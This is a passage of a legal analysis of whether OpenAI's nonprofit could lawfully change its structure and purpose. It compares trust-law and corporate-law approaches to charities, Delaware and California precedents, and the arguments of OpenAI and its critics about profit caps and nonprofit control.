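The law professor Robert Katz defends this flexibility on policy grounds, arguing in *Let Charitable Directors Direct* (2005) that the law should keep trusts and corporations distinct so that people can choose the rules that suit them. If every charity had to follow trust rules, founders who wanted a flexible board would have to pay lawyers to draft exceptions, and some might give less. Donors who make unrestricted gifts may also want the board to respond to unforeseen needs. And many charities live mainly on fees and investment income, so it is hard to identify whose instructions their boards would be violating.

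Katz concedes that this works best for founders and donors who know the difference between a trust and a corporation, and that it causes problems for those who do not. This is a large concession because most American charities are corporations, and few donors have read the charity's certificate of incorporation or checked who may amend it.

Brody takes the more qualified position that trust law and corporate law are converging, but in different directions on different subjects. Courts increasingly judge trustees' care by corporate standards, while they apply trust doctrine to corporations that want to escape a donor's restriction. So a hospital corporation that accepts money for research into one disease would generally need cy-près to spend it on something else, just as a trustee would. Brody also stresses that a charity's leaders must notice when the public's needs change and ask to modify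 restrictions that no longer make sense.

Even *Oberly* is less one-sided than its language about form suggests. Walsh added in a footnote that trust law might not have changed the result, because the directors would still have had to prove the swap was in the beneficiaries' best interests, which is close to proving it was fair.

### The trust view

In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), Massachusetts's highest court illustrated the worry about unlimited amendment with the example of a home for abandoned animals. People who give to such a home, the court observed, do not expect a future board to devote the charity to vivisection. They attach no conditions because they trust the home to decide how best to look after animals, and it is a stretch to read their silence as consent to any lawful charitable use.

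Supporters of the trust view make two proposals, both of which Katz rejects. The first would add a "duty of obedience" to the directors' duties of care and loyalty, requiring them to keep to the charity's original mission unless something extraordinary happened, such as the mission becoming impossible, illegal or impracticable. The second would treat unrestricted gifts, and perhaps other assets, as if they were held in trust for the purposes in the certificate when the charity received them. Founders and donors could opt out of either rule, so the disagreement is partly about who should have to add a clause to get the rule they want.

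Marion Fremont-Smith, a Harvard authority on charity law, would go further. She prefers the English rule, under which cy-près and deviation apply to all of a charitable corporation's assets, whatever their source and whether or not a donor restricted them. She would also have courts apply both doctrines liberally, which answers much of the complaint that trust law would leave charities stuck with obsolete missions. A board with a good reason to change course could still do so, but it would need a court's approval.

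The analogy to business corporations is weakest on the need for an outside check. Stockholders who dislike a company's new direction can vote the directors out or sell their shares, but the public that OpenAI's nonprofit serves can do neither. Katz admits that mission accountability can look "vacuous" in a charity with a self-perpetuating board and little donated income, because the board only has to follow its own chosen objectives until it changes them.

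Some courts have been receptive. In *Banner Health System v. Long* (2003), South Dakota's Supreme Court accepted that a court could, on some legal theories, impose a trust on the general assets of a nonprofit health corporation that was selling its facilities. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, specialists in nonprofit law at UCLA, applied similar reasoning to OpenAI in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). They argue that a nonprofit's founders publicly promise that it will advance its stated purposes, and that its board cannot simply withdraw that promise.

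The trust view is most persuasive when a charity has raised money for something specific, and the corporate view is most persuasive when the charity's purposes are so broad that almost any good use fits them. Donner's foundation had a purpose of the broad kind, to promote "the well-being of mankind". OpenAI's nonprofit also aims to benefit everybody, but through one technology, and it reported almost $50 million in donations and grants for 2018 alone.

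### Whether the board may amend the purpose

In Delaware the answer is probably yes, at least procedurally. The certificate specifies who may amend it, and OpenAI's board used that power to revise the purpose clause in 2020. Lawyers Alliance's *Changing the Purposes Clause*, a guide for New York nonprofits, notes that Delaware allows "substantially more flexibility". It also warns against confusing a purpose clause with a mission statement, which appears on websites and in fundraising material and is not legally binding.

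But *Oberly* also sets a limit. Walsh wrote that the people who control a charitable corporation have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is contrary to the certificate and therefore ultra vires, meaning beyond the corporation's powers, and even approval by independent directors would not make it valid.

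It is unclear whether this duty limits amendments to the certificate. On one reading, directors must serve whatever purpose the certificate currently states, so a board could do something the certificate forbids by amending it first. On another, the amendment itself can threaten the charity's goals, so a court can strike it down. The second reading makes better sense of the word "special", since the duty would protect very little if directors could avoid it by amending the certificate. But neither Kirby nor Donner settles the point. The Kirby directors were accused of self-dealing and entrenchment, not of changing the foundation's purpose, and the Donner directors moved money between two charities with nearly the same aims.

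New York's highest court has settled this question by applying rules close to trust law to charitable corporations. Joseph Palmer Knapp set up a foundation in 1923 to help employees of companies he owned or controlled. In the 1980s its directors tried to move its assets to a related foundation in North Carolina that did not share this purpose. In *Alco Gravure, Inc. v. Knapp Foundation*, the court held that a charity's statutory power to amend its certificate of incorporation does not let it depart from the purposes for which people gave the money, unless it also satisfies "quasi-cy pres" principles. The court found those principles in the parts of New York's nonprofit statute on administering a charity's assets and distributing them when it dissolves.

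Jasen, dissenting in *Alco Gravure*, thought this gutted a statute meant to give charities broad freedom to govern themselves. The disagreement is largely about how to read one state's legislation, so it is of limited use as a guide to Delaware law. Still, Meyer's reasoning shows that a general power to amend need not include a power to release funds the charity already holds from their purpose.

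### Whether older money can follow the new purpose

California's courts have drawn that line most firmly. *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust*, the April 2025 petition to California's attorney general, relies on a 1953 decision about the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society. The California Supreme Court held there that a charitable corporation that accepts assets creates a trust for its declared purposes, just as if the donor had expressly limited the gift. This is almost the reverse of *Denckla*, because a Delaware court finds no technical trust without express conditions, while a California court takes the condition from the corporation's own articles.

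OpenAI replied that the petition's cases had nothing to do with its restructuring. In the Pioneer Society case and *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), a charity had allegedly transferred assets to its own members. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, received equity at fair value for what it transferred in 2019, and still holds its assets for charity.

That distinction is fair, but it does not account for two other California cases in which the money was to stay in charitable use. The first, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), concerned a college founded to teach osteopathy. A majority of its trustees decided to turn it into a conventional medical school, and minority trustees sued. The trial court dismissed their case, but the California Supreme Court revived it. The court held that the minority trustees could sue to enforce the charitable trust and that their allegations,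 if true, could amount to a breach of it, even though the college would still be a nonprofit that trained doctors. The court did not finally decide whether the change was unlawful.

In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a hospital corporation in Los Angeles leased out its hospital and planned to use the rent for free clinics in poor neighborhoods. Its articles were broad enough that the board could plausibly describe such clinics as part of its purpose. An appeals court nevertheless held that the corporation could not give up running a hospital in favor of clinics, because it had presented itself to the public as a hospital for decades and had raised money as one. The court looked beyond the articles to what the charity had done, and the petitioners urge the same approach for OpenAI.

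In *Holden Hospital Corp. v. Southern Illinois Hospital Corp.* (1961), which Wolcott cites in support of *Denckla*, the Illinois Supreme Court took the corporate view of a plan to carry on a hospital's work at a different site. Patients would still have had a hospital after the move, whereas in *Queen of Angels* people who needed overnight care would have found a clinic. The two results may therefore owe as much to the distinction between means and purpose as to any disagreement about corporations, although the courts' reasoning also differs.

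In Massachusetts, under *Hahnemann*, as Katz summarizes it, a board may change a charity's purpose by amending its articles, but restricted gifts it received before the change may not be spent on the new purpose. That leaves more room for dispute about unrestricted gifts. A 2003 American Law Institute draft, which Brody helped to write, would have let a charitable corporation use everything except restricted gifts for either its old purposes or its new ones.

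OpenAI's situation is harder than any of these because its assets have changed form. Donations made before 2019 paid for research, and the nonprofit exchanged the results for an interest in the capped-profit company, which it later exchanged for stock. A court that found a trust would normally apply it to whatever replaced the original property. But most of the growth in value came after investors had put in billions of dollars, and the court would have to decide how far the trust extends to the nonprofit's share of that growth.

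### Whether a court must approve

Delaware's two leading cases do not require a charitable corporation to get a court's permission before it acts. It is up to the attorney general to challenge a decision. If directors with a personal interest approved a deal, they must prove that it was entirely fair. If independent directors approved it, the burden of proof moves to the attorney general. Walsh said that courts should still examine such approvals more closely in a charity than in a business, but did not say how much.

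The fairness test does not especially favor the charity. Delaware's attorney general complained that Alleghany had saved $26 million in tax through the share swap and had given the foundation none of it. Walsh replied that the proper comparison was with what the foundation could have obtained elsewhere, and that any price above its next best alternative was fair. If a court applied that approach to OpenAI, critics would have to show that the nonprofit had a better option, which might include refusing to change the structure at all. Evidence of how much investors gained from losing the profit caps would not by itself show that the exchange was unfair.

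Walsh also explained that by failing to challenge a transaction in which directors have an interest, the attorney general would "effectively ratify it on behalf of the beneficiaries". Delaware's decision not to object in 2025 therefore has more legal significance than its name suggests. But Walsh was discussing conflicts of interest, and it does not follow that an attorney general's silence can authorize a new charitable purpose.

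Delaware's judges continue to apply corporate law to charities in detail. In *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc*, a widow had given away about $80,000 of her late husband's foundation's money before anyone had elected her a director, and she asked the Court of Chancery to backdate her election. In April 2026 Magistrate Wright recommended refusing, because Delaware's corporation statute lets a court validate a defective act but not backdate it. He added that the court could use its equitable powers to appoint her from then on, so a charity is still subject to equity when it is a corporation.

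Grumbach (1996) describes how charitable corporations in New York must seek court approval before making fundamental changes, and how judges readily let interested outsiders take part. The best-known example is *Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital v. Spitzer* (1999). The board wanted to close the hospital, sell its valuable Manhattan buildings and use the proceeds for outpatient clinics. New York's statute required the hospital to show that the terms were fair and reasonable and that the sale would promote the corporation's purposes. The judge found that it had shown neither. He invoked the duty of obedience and was troubled that the board had decided to sell the property before seriously considering a new mission.

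The facts and outcome resemble those of *Queen of Angels*, but the legal basis was different. The New York court applied a statute that governs large sales of assets and did not have to decide whether the hospital was technically a trustee. A state can therefore give a charity's mission much of the protection of trust law without calling the charity a trust.

California's attorney general is also entitled to notice of some transactions. The petition argues that a section of the state's corporations code required OpenAI to notify the office of its 2019 transfer of assets. OpenAI says it did report the change, and cites a registration renewal dated November 30, 2020, about 20 months after it announced the capped-profit company. A notice requirement gives the attorney general a chance to object, but it is much weaker than requiring the charity to persuade a judge.

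The American Law Institute has since tried to bring the states' laws closer together. Its *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, published in 2021, sets out a single law for charities "to the extent possible", whether they are trusts, corporations or something else. One chapter covers changes in purpose and organization, and another covers restrictions on assets. Horwitz was the lead reporter, responsible for drafting it, and Fremont-Smith worked on it with her until 2017.

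Horwitz and Chan Loui's article in Bloomberg Law takes a position close to trust law. A nonprofit that wants to redirect its assets must typically persuade a court that its existing purpose has failed in one of the ways that cy-près recognizes, and that the new purpose approximates the old. Under the 2003 draft, by contrast, a corporation's board could change the purpose without finding that the current one had failed. The article gives Horwitz and Chan Loui's own view of the law, and Delaware courts do not have to follow a Restatement in any case. But it suggests that expert opinion has moved some way from the position Katz defended in 2005.

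### Delaware law or California law

OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so a court would have to choose between these approaches. American courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, such as elections and relations between the directors and the corporation, so that two states don't place conflicting demands on the same board.

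The petition accepts that Delaware law governs matters such as adopting bylaws and holding meetings, but argues that California law governs the trust on the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI has always had its headquarters in California, where it built up its assets and did its work. The petition also relies on California's charity-supervision statute, which extends to charities from other states.

The statute clearly gives California's attorney general a role. It less clearly displaces Delaware's rules about what the directors may do, because a state can supervise a charity incorporated elsewhere while holding it to the law of its home state. The petition's main precedent for setting aside the internal-affairs rule, *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), is an imperfect fit. The chief executive of a Delaware corporation based in California said that the company had forced him out for raising concerns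 about possible wrongdoing. The court let him rely on California law because punishing a whistleblower offends public policy and goes beyond the ordinary business of choosing executives. The petitioners can argue that diverting charitable assets also goes beyond internal business. But the purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit appears in its certificate, and amending a certificate is a core internal affair.

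A court might reasonably apply Delaware law to whether the board validly amended the purpose and California law to what the nonprofit may do with assets it already held, as the petitioners suggest. The California memorandum loosely supports this division, since it describes the directors' duties under Delaware law and cites a California statute for the attorney general's authority over the assets. But the parties were negotiating a settlement and did not need to agree on which law would prevail in a lawsuit.

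OpenAI declined to argue the point in its May 2025 letter, saying it was not worth addressing while the company was cooperating with both attorneys general. It argued instead that it would win even if all of the nonprofit's assets were in trust, because those assets were mainly stakes in the capped-profit company and nobody had diverted them to private use. This argument does not make the choice of law unimportant, because under *Queen of Angels* the question is not only whether the charity kept the value of its property. The court in that case objected to what the hospital was giving up, even though the hospital was going to spend its rent on the sick.

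Elon Musk's lawsuit raised a narrower version of the trust argument, based on his own early donations rather than on everything the nonprofit owned. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the question of whether a charitable trust existed "a toss-up", in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She later refused to decide the claim in OpenAI's favor before trial, and in May 2026 dismissed it as filed too late, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

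The choice between Delaware and California matters most if OpenAI's purpose has changed. If the restructurings altered only the means, Delaware's corporate rules would leave the decision largely to the board, as long as the terms were fair. Even a California court that found that the assets were held in trust could allow the change, either through equitable deviation or as a use of the directors' ordinary powers. If the restructurings altered the purpose, a California court would have strong precedents for stopping the nonprofit from using its older assets for the new purpose, while a Delaware court would have to decide for the first time how far Walsh's "special duty" reaches.

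## The case that OpenAI changed only its means

OpenAI's fullest public defense of its restructurings is the letter its lawyers sent to California's attorney general on May 15, 2025, ten days after the board decided to keep the nonprofit in control. The lawyers were answering the April petition, which accused OpenAI of diverting charitable assets. They invoked neither equitable deviation nor cy-près. On their account, OpenAI needed neither because its purpose had never changed and the board had only found better ways to pursue it. But a court applying either doctrine would have to examine the same facts.

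### One mission, several structures

According to OpenAI's lawyers, the founders adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity in 2015, and each later structure was a way to fund it. The capped-profit company adopted the same mission in 2019, and the PBC would too. OpenAI (2024) had given a slightly different account five months earlier, when it announced the December 2024 plan. It wrote that it had "rephrased" its mission around the time it created the capped-profit company, and that the words and approach had changed to serve the same goal. New wording need not mean a new purpose, but whether it did here depends on the text of the certificate.

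The lawyers put most weight on control. The nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, and the company could not be sold or change its mission without the nonprofit's consent. Even if this is weaker than running the business directly, as critics say, a charity with this control can plausibly call the business an instrument rather than an investment, which is all it would be if the charity merely owned shares.

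The board's decision to keep control also let the lawyers dismiss much of the petition as an attack on an abandoned plan. The petitioners had compared OpenAI to the nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s, when California regulators demanded that the full value of the providers' assets go to independent foundations. The lawyers answered that OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting, and that the regulators had relied on a statute covering only health facilities.

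The lawyers relied on the independent valuation of the assets that the charity transferred in 2019, though their letter gives neither the figure nor the valuer's name. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which the lawyers were answering, asked the attorney general to find out whether the parties had negotiated the terms at arm's length. But even the petitioners called the 2019 structure "technically acceptable", because the nonprofit's board kept control of the new company. *Not for Private Gain* (2025) urged the attorneys general to preserve that structure.

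Private returns are the awkward part of OpenAI's case, since the certificate forbids the charity to enrich private people. The lawyers treated these returns as, in effect, a cost of pursuing the mission. OpenAI had warned investors that it might never make a profit and could put all its cash flow back into research. Employees received stakes because OpenAI could not otherwise have hired and kept the people it needed. Altman appears to have thought this way about staff as early as 2015. Not for Private Gain quotes a message from that year in which he proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology on the world's behalf while the people working on it got "startup-like compensation if it works". He did not mention outside investors in that passage.

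### Mozilla and the hospitals

OpenAI's lawyers used Mozilla, which develops the Firefox web browser, as their main example of a charity that runs a business. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation promotes an open and accessible internet, partly through a for-profit subsidiary, Mozilla Corporation, which earns revenue and has worked with companies such as Google and Yahoo. The lawyers were answering the argument that OpenAI's nonprofit had violated its tax exemption by creating private benefits. The example supports the argument about means equally well, because a charity does not change its purpose merely by setting up a company.

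But the Mozilla Foundation owns its subsidiary outright. Google and Yahoo paid to have their search engines in the browser and got no share of the profits, whereas OpenAI sold its first investors claims to returns of up to 100 times their investment. The comparison therefore supports the least controversial part of the 2019 restructuring.

Hospitals provide a closer precedent. *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, by the law professor Darryll Jones, describes how nonprofit hospitals that needed private capital pressed the tax authorities to let them share profits with investors. In 1998 the Internal Revenue Service set out how a charity could do so through a joint venture, if the charity kept control and the venture served the charity's purpose. The charity has to prove only that sharing profits would "better serve" the public benefit, not that it is indispensable. Unlike Mozilla's example,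 the ruling shows that American regulators have long accepted profit-sharing as one way of carrying out a charitable purpose, although a tax ruling cannot settle what a charity's own purpose allows.

### The cases about members

The facts of the two precedents that OpenAI's lawyers set aside do differ from OpenAI's. In the Supreme Court of California's *In re L. A. County Pioneer Society* (1953), a dwindling historical society had bought a building with about $53,000 it received from a member, Emma Stoltenberg. In 1948 the remaining members decided to dissolve the society and divide its assets, about $95,000, among themselves. The court upheld an order giving the money to another historical society as trustee.

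In *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), the Supreme Court of California considered a dispute over the land of Medicine Lodge, a nonprofit that worked to build the character of boys in and around El Monte. Medicine Lodge dissolved in 1961 and gave the land to its members. The court found that the organization's articles mixed charitable purposes with the members' own friendship and entertainment, so it allowed the members to contest the attorney general's claim. It did not finally decide whether the land was charitable property.

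The lawyers are right that neither case prohibits the capped-profit company. But the petitioners had cited the cases for a general rule about charitable assets that also covers charities whose members take nothing. In the Pioneer Society case, the Supreme Court of California wrote that the law can correct a charitable corporation that departs from its stated purposes, just as it would correct a trustee. The members also could not free the society's existing assets "by the device of renouncing the purposes expressed in its articles". The lawyers' distinction therefore answers the charge that somebody took the charity's property, but not the charge that OpenAI used it for a different purpose.

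### The evidence of changed circumstances

OpenAI says that it misjudged what AGI would require. It says it thought at first that progress depended on the ideas of top researchers and that supercomputers were less important. As a charity, it raised $137 million in cash, along with computing credits and discounts of $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from the cloud businesses of Microsoft and Google. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. The cash, credits and discounts together came to roughly 2.4 percent of that.

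The lawyers' most striking figure is the 17,000-fold rise in the computing power required from GPT-1 to GPT-3, a doubling about every seven weeks. It suggests that the board was right to expect enormous growth, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI needed investors' money than it appears. OpenAI released GPT-3 after creating the capped-profit company, and it could train such a large model partly because it had raised that money.

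The lawyers also wrote that developing GPT-3 cost billions of dollars. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account of its fundraising. In 2019 the capped-profit company raised a little over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft. With the donations and credits, the total was about $1.3 billion.

The evidence from the later rounds is that some investors declined to invest and others attached conditions. OpenAI said in a court filing, quoted in Not for Private Gain, that investors could escape certain funding commitments or take their money back with interest if it failed to simplify its capital structure. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion round led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

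Its rivals were spending on a similar scale. OpenAI's lawyers cited Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google's plan to spend $75 billion. Altman told employees that OpenAI currently needed hundreds of billions of dollars to make its services available to everybody and might eventually need trillions.

Most of these figures come from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that it had little choice. Its lawyers did not say which investors declined, how many there were, or how much they might have invested. But investors offering billions could be expected to want ordinary stock, and the press reports are consistent with OpenAI's account of the investors' conditions.

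### Whether the old terms hindered the purpose

The case for equitable deviation is fairly strong for the 2019 restructuring. OpenAI's original method was to run a nonprofit laboratory that did its own research, lived on donations and had no investors to repay. A trustee who wanted to depart from that method would have to show that the founders had not anticipated the problem. Courts look for evidence like OpenAI's change of mind about computing power. Altman said in 2022 that OpenAI had not expected massive scale to be so important.

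The founders almost certainly anticipated rich for-profit rivals, though, since they started OpenAI partly out of concern that Google would build AGI first. They also expected the work to be expensive, since OpenAI began with pledges of $1 billion. But they seem not to have foreseen needing ten times that much. OpenAI's own 2019 estimate was that high, so the pledges would have covered only a tenth of it even if every backer had paid in full. Stephen Girard's trustees lost largely because he had expected his school's income to fluctuate and had told it what to do when money was short, whereas the pledges gave OpenAI no such instruction.

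It is harder to say whether the old method hindered the purpose. If the purpose required OpenAI to build AGI, or come close, then by OpenAI's own estimate a laboratory funded by donations could not have achieved it. The evidence would then satisfy even the Second Restatement, which requires substantial impairment of the purpose. But if OpenAI could have served its purpose by studying safety, publishing research and advising governments, the old laboratory could have continued on a modest scale. In that case the evidence might satisfy only the Third Restatement, under which it is enough that the change furthers the purpose.

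A court following Judge Ott's approach in the Barnes case would also ask what else OpenAI had tried. Altman said in 2023 that it had "tried and failed enough to raise the money as a nonprofit", but the lawyers did not describe those attempts. In OpenAI's favor, the capped-profit company was a fairly limited change, because it left the board in charge and kept the mission ahead of profit.

### Whether the purpose had failed

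None of this comes close to satisfying cy-près. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, applies the test and finds that OpenAI's purpose has certainly not become unlawful, impossible or wasteful. OpenAI's lawyers in effect agreed when they told the attorney general that more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT and that OpenAI was continuing to deliver on its mission. The evidence might show that it was impracticable to do the most advanced research on donations alone, but relying on donations is a method, unless the purpose was to do such research as a charity without investors.

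Even if a court found the purpose impracticable, cy-près would not obviously help OpenAI. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charitable Trust Doctrine* says that any new purpose would also have to be charitable and, in California, as near as possible to the old one. A court might tell the nonprofit to fund other people's work on safe and beneficial AI, but the court would have no reason to offer investors better terms. So OpenAI is better off arguing that its purpose is intact.

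### From needing capital to removing the caps

OpenAI chose the caps in 2019 as part of its solution to the need for capital, so that need does not automatically justify removing them in 2025. It already expected to need billions of dollars, and it must have known that investors would prefer unlimited returns. A court might therefore treat investors' dislike of the caps as a problem that OpenAI had anticipated. By 2025, however, the amount it needed had grown from about $10 billion to hundreds of billions, and the number and wealth of its rivals had also changed.

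OpenAI can fairly reply that the caps were never a founder's term. The board introduced them, and a board can usually replace a method it has adopted. On this view, removing the caps was an ordinary business decision that had to be fair to the charity but needed no other special justification. But the caps limited how far OpenAI had moved from its original model, in which no investor received anything. Anyone who thinks the 2019 restructuring was acceptable only because of its safeguards will want a separate reason for removing one.

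Jones accepts OpenAI's claim that it needed capital, but he finds it remarkable that the caps put investors off. He calls a limit of 100 times the investment theoretical at best, and concludes that investors will reject even limits they might never reach. The first round's cap may have been theoretical, but later caps were much lower. According to the petition, Microsoft invested $13 billion and its cap was apparently $92 billion, or about seven times its money. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft's 27 percent of the company was worth about $135 billion. The cap and the stake are not strictly comparable, since the cap limited payments over many years, while the price of the stock could fall. Still, removing the cap was probably worth a lot to Microsoft.

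This is a difficulty for OpenAI because Microsoft had already invested on capped terms. Offering unlimited returns may attract new investment, but it wasn't needed to obtain the money Microsoft had already put in. OpenAI's best answer is that new investors wanted a simple structure in which everyone held the same kind of stock, and that older investors had to give something up to create it. According to the petition, Microsoft had been entitled to 75 percent of profits until it recovered its investment. OpenAI says all stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in the company's value. The exchange may have been fair, but outsiders would need to know all the old terms to judge.

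A court would also ask whether smaller changes would have been enough. OpenAI might have kept the old investors' caps and offered ordinary stock only to new ones, or raised the caps further, although either would have left the structure complicated. The court would have some reason to press the point, because OpenAI evidently had more room to negotiate than its December 2024 plan implied. In defending that plan, OpenAI complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, yet the restructuring went ahead even after the board decided to keep control. The lawyers did not say whether investors would have accepted some form of cap. OpenAI had also agreed to the investors' conditions before it cited them as a reason to restructure.

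Altman's reason for dropping the caps was the growth of competition. On this view, the caps were there to stop one company's investors from taking most of the wealth that AGI created, and competition now prevents that. The argument is reasonable, but if competition were going to keep returns modest, few investors would reach their limits, and they would lose little by keeping the caps. The investors evidently thought their returns might be large.

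The strongest reason for the change is the one OpenAI's lawyers argued, that exchanging the old interests for stock would give the nonprofit "more immediate access to capital". The residual might have paid nothing for many years, since the petition cites projections that OpenAI would make no profit until 2029. The nonprofit might be able to sell stock much sooner and spend the money on its mission. If the exchange was fair, this would probably satisfy the Third Restatement, since the change would further the purpose. Under the Second Restatement, OpenAI would have to show that keeping the caps would have substantially impaired the purpose, and the evidence it has made public is too weak to show this.

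### Whether the mission requires OpenAI to lead

All this evidence is about keeping up with other AI companies, and critics object that keeping up is not OpenAI's purpose. Not for Private Gain argues that building AGI is only one way to pursue the mission, and that attracting talent and staying at the forefront advance it indirectly at best. It quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, who said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". It also points out that OpenAI's structure was always going to put it at a competitive disadvantage. If the founders accepted that disadvantage to put the mission first, conventional companies' easier access to capital is not an unforeseen obstacle.

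OpenAI's reply comes from its Charter, which states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's impact on society effectively, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This is plausible, since the company that builds the most advanced system decides how to test it, when to release it and who can use it, while others can only try to influence those decisions. OpenAI also argues that its leadership can inspire other organizations to advance the mission. When the restructuring closed, Taylor wrote that it gave OpenAI the ability to "keep pushing the frontier of AI" and a structure to ensure that progress served everyone.

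The Charter is better evidence than a lawyer's letter, since OpenAI published it in 2018, before it had investors to please. But by the lawyers' own account, the board already recognized that rising computing costs threatened the mission, so the Charter was not entirely independent of the funding problem. The Charter also helps the critics. It says OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI, and it promises that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and would assist it instead. If OpenAI can fulfill its mission by helping a rival, the mission cannot require it to build AGI first, though it may still require OpenAI to be close enough to the leading developers for its help to be useful.

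To justify removing the caps, OpenAI has to show that it can serve its mission properly only near the frontier, that staying there costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and that investors will not provide that much if their returns are capped. The evidence about cost is good, but the evidence about investors is incomplete, and the claim that OpenAI needs to be near the frontier rests mainly on its own judgment. A Delaware court might well defer to that judgment if independent and well-informed directors had made it, but a court deciding whether to allow equitable deviation would want proof.

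OpenAI's success also helps humanity only if OpenAI would handle AGI better than its competitors. Its lawyers said it would, warning that AGI might otherwise end up with a few powerful people and companies that had no charitable mission. Not for Private Gain answers that OpenAI's main advantage over those companies is its legal duty to put humanity first, so OpenAI weakens the case for its own success when it gives up safeguards to compete. This objection lost some force when the board kept control. It also applies less directly to the caps, which determined who received the profits and not how OpenAI built its systems.

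OpenAI described its competitors in two different ways in May 2025. In a letter to employees published on May 5, Altman wrote of "many great AGI companies" and noted that Anthropic and xAI were public benefit corporations too. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers stressed that xAI had no charitable mission and warned of what would happen if such companies won. Altman may only have meant that the competitors were capable. But whether OpenAI stays in front matters much less if its competitors can be trusted with AGI. If they can't, it still matters whether one company comes to dominate, and Altman said the caps had made sense as a response to that danger.

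## The case that OpenAI changed its purpose

Critics made two different arguments in 2025 for stopping the restructuring. In a petition of April 9, nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations accused OpenAI of diverting charitable assets to private profit. The campaign Not For Private Gain argued that giving up nonprofit control would defeat OpenAI's purpose. It also wanted OpenAI to keep the limit on investors' profits, but did not treat the limit as equally essential. The difference affects the remedy, because a court can order a charity's directors to return diverted money, but no payment can make up for losing control if the purpose depends on it.

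Much of this criticism targeted a plan that OpenAI later dropped. The petition, Not For Private Gain's first letter and a brief by 12 former employees all date from April 2025 and criticized the December 2024 plan to end nonprofit control. Not For Private Gain's May letter addressed the revised plan, and its November statement addressed the completed deal.

### Charitable assets and private profit

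*Petition for Attorney General Action* describes a diversion in several stages. In 2019 the nonprofit moved its staff, research and computing resources into the capped-profit company. In 2020 it removed from its certificate a commitment to seek to open source its technology (publish it for others to use and modify). In November 2023 the board tried to remove Altman and failed. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the board's control of the business.

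The petitioners counted much more than donations as charitable assets. These assets included OpenAI Gym, a 2016 toolkit for training AI systems by trial and error; OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2; and GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. A trust that covered only the nonprofit's cash would be small compared with the business OpenAI has since built, but one that also covered the early research would give the charity a claim to part of what grew out of that research.

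The petitioners made their case harder by accepting the basic legality of the 2019 transfer. They wrote that it avoided "clear impermissibility" only because the nonprofit's board controlled the new company, and they cited federal tax cases about whether charities had kept control of their ventures with private investors. They therefore had to show that this control had failed in practice to prove that OpenAI had already diverted its assets by 2025.

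The petition relies mainly on the events of November 2023. According to the petition, Altman had misled the board about OpenAI's safety processes and had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund with $175 million in commitments. After the board dismissed him, Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, who had large financial interests in the company, forced the board to take him back. The petition is not reliable on every detail. It says the board learned from Twitter about the full release of GPT-2, but the article it cites is about the launch of ChatGPT.

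This episode is better evidence of a weak board than of diverted assets. The directors kept their legal powers, and the petition does not identify any property that left the charity as a result. The petitioners argued that courts look past formal control to see who really benefits. In a 1979 case they cited, the United States Tax Court found that a nonprofit "was simply the instrument to subsidize the for-profit corporations" connected with it. OpenAI's investors benefited from the nonprofit's early work, but they also subsidized its continuation with billions of dollars.

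The petitioners made a more concrete complaint about the division of profits. They reported that once Microsoft had recovered its $13 billion, it would receive 49 percent of profits and the nonprofit only 2 percent, until Microsoft reached its cap. That share looks small for a charity that had supplied the original research and staff, though the nonprofit also held the right to all profits above the caps.

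The complaint about open source is the petition's most direct claim that OpenAI's purpose changed. OpenAI amended its open-source clause soon after Microsoft's first investment, and Microsoft gained the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's technology, so the petitioners inferred that the motive was profit. They also acknowledged serious arguments against releasing powerful AI openly, so a board worried only about misuse might have made the same change. Under *Queen of Angels*, though, a charity may not spend its existing assets on a new use merely because that use is desirable. The claim therefore depends more on what the old clause required than on why the board amended it.

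The petitioners asked Bonta to sue, obtain a full accounting, and have the charitable assets transferred to organizations independent of OpenAI. They wanted any valuation to include the nonprofit's right to control the business and to be at least $97.4 billion, the amount a group led by Musk had offered for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, well above that minimum, but it stayed with a board the petitioners distrusted. It was also a smaller share of the company's value. The bid was almost a third of the $300 billion at which press reports then valued OpenAI, while the Foundation received 26 percent of a more valuable company.

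The petitioners' remedy would not have required cy-près, since it would have changed only who pursued the purpose, not the purpose itself. The court in the Pioneer Society case similarly gave the money to another historical society. Unlike Not For Private Gain, the petitioners were willing to put a price on control and move the proceeds elsewhere.

### Control as part of the purpose

Not For Private Gain sent its first letter on April 17. Fortune counted more than 30 experts among the signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees. The economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

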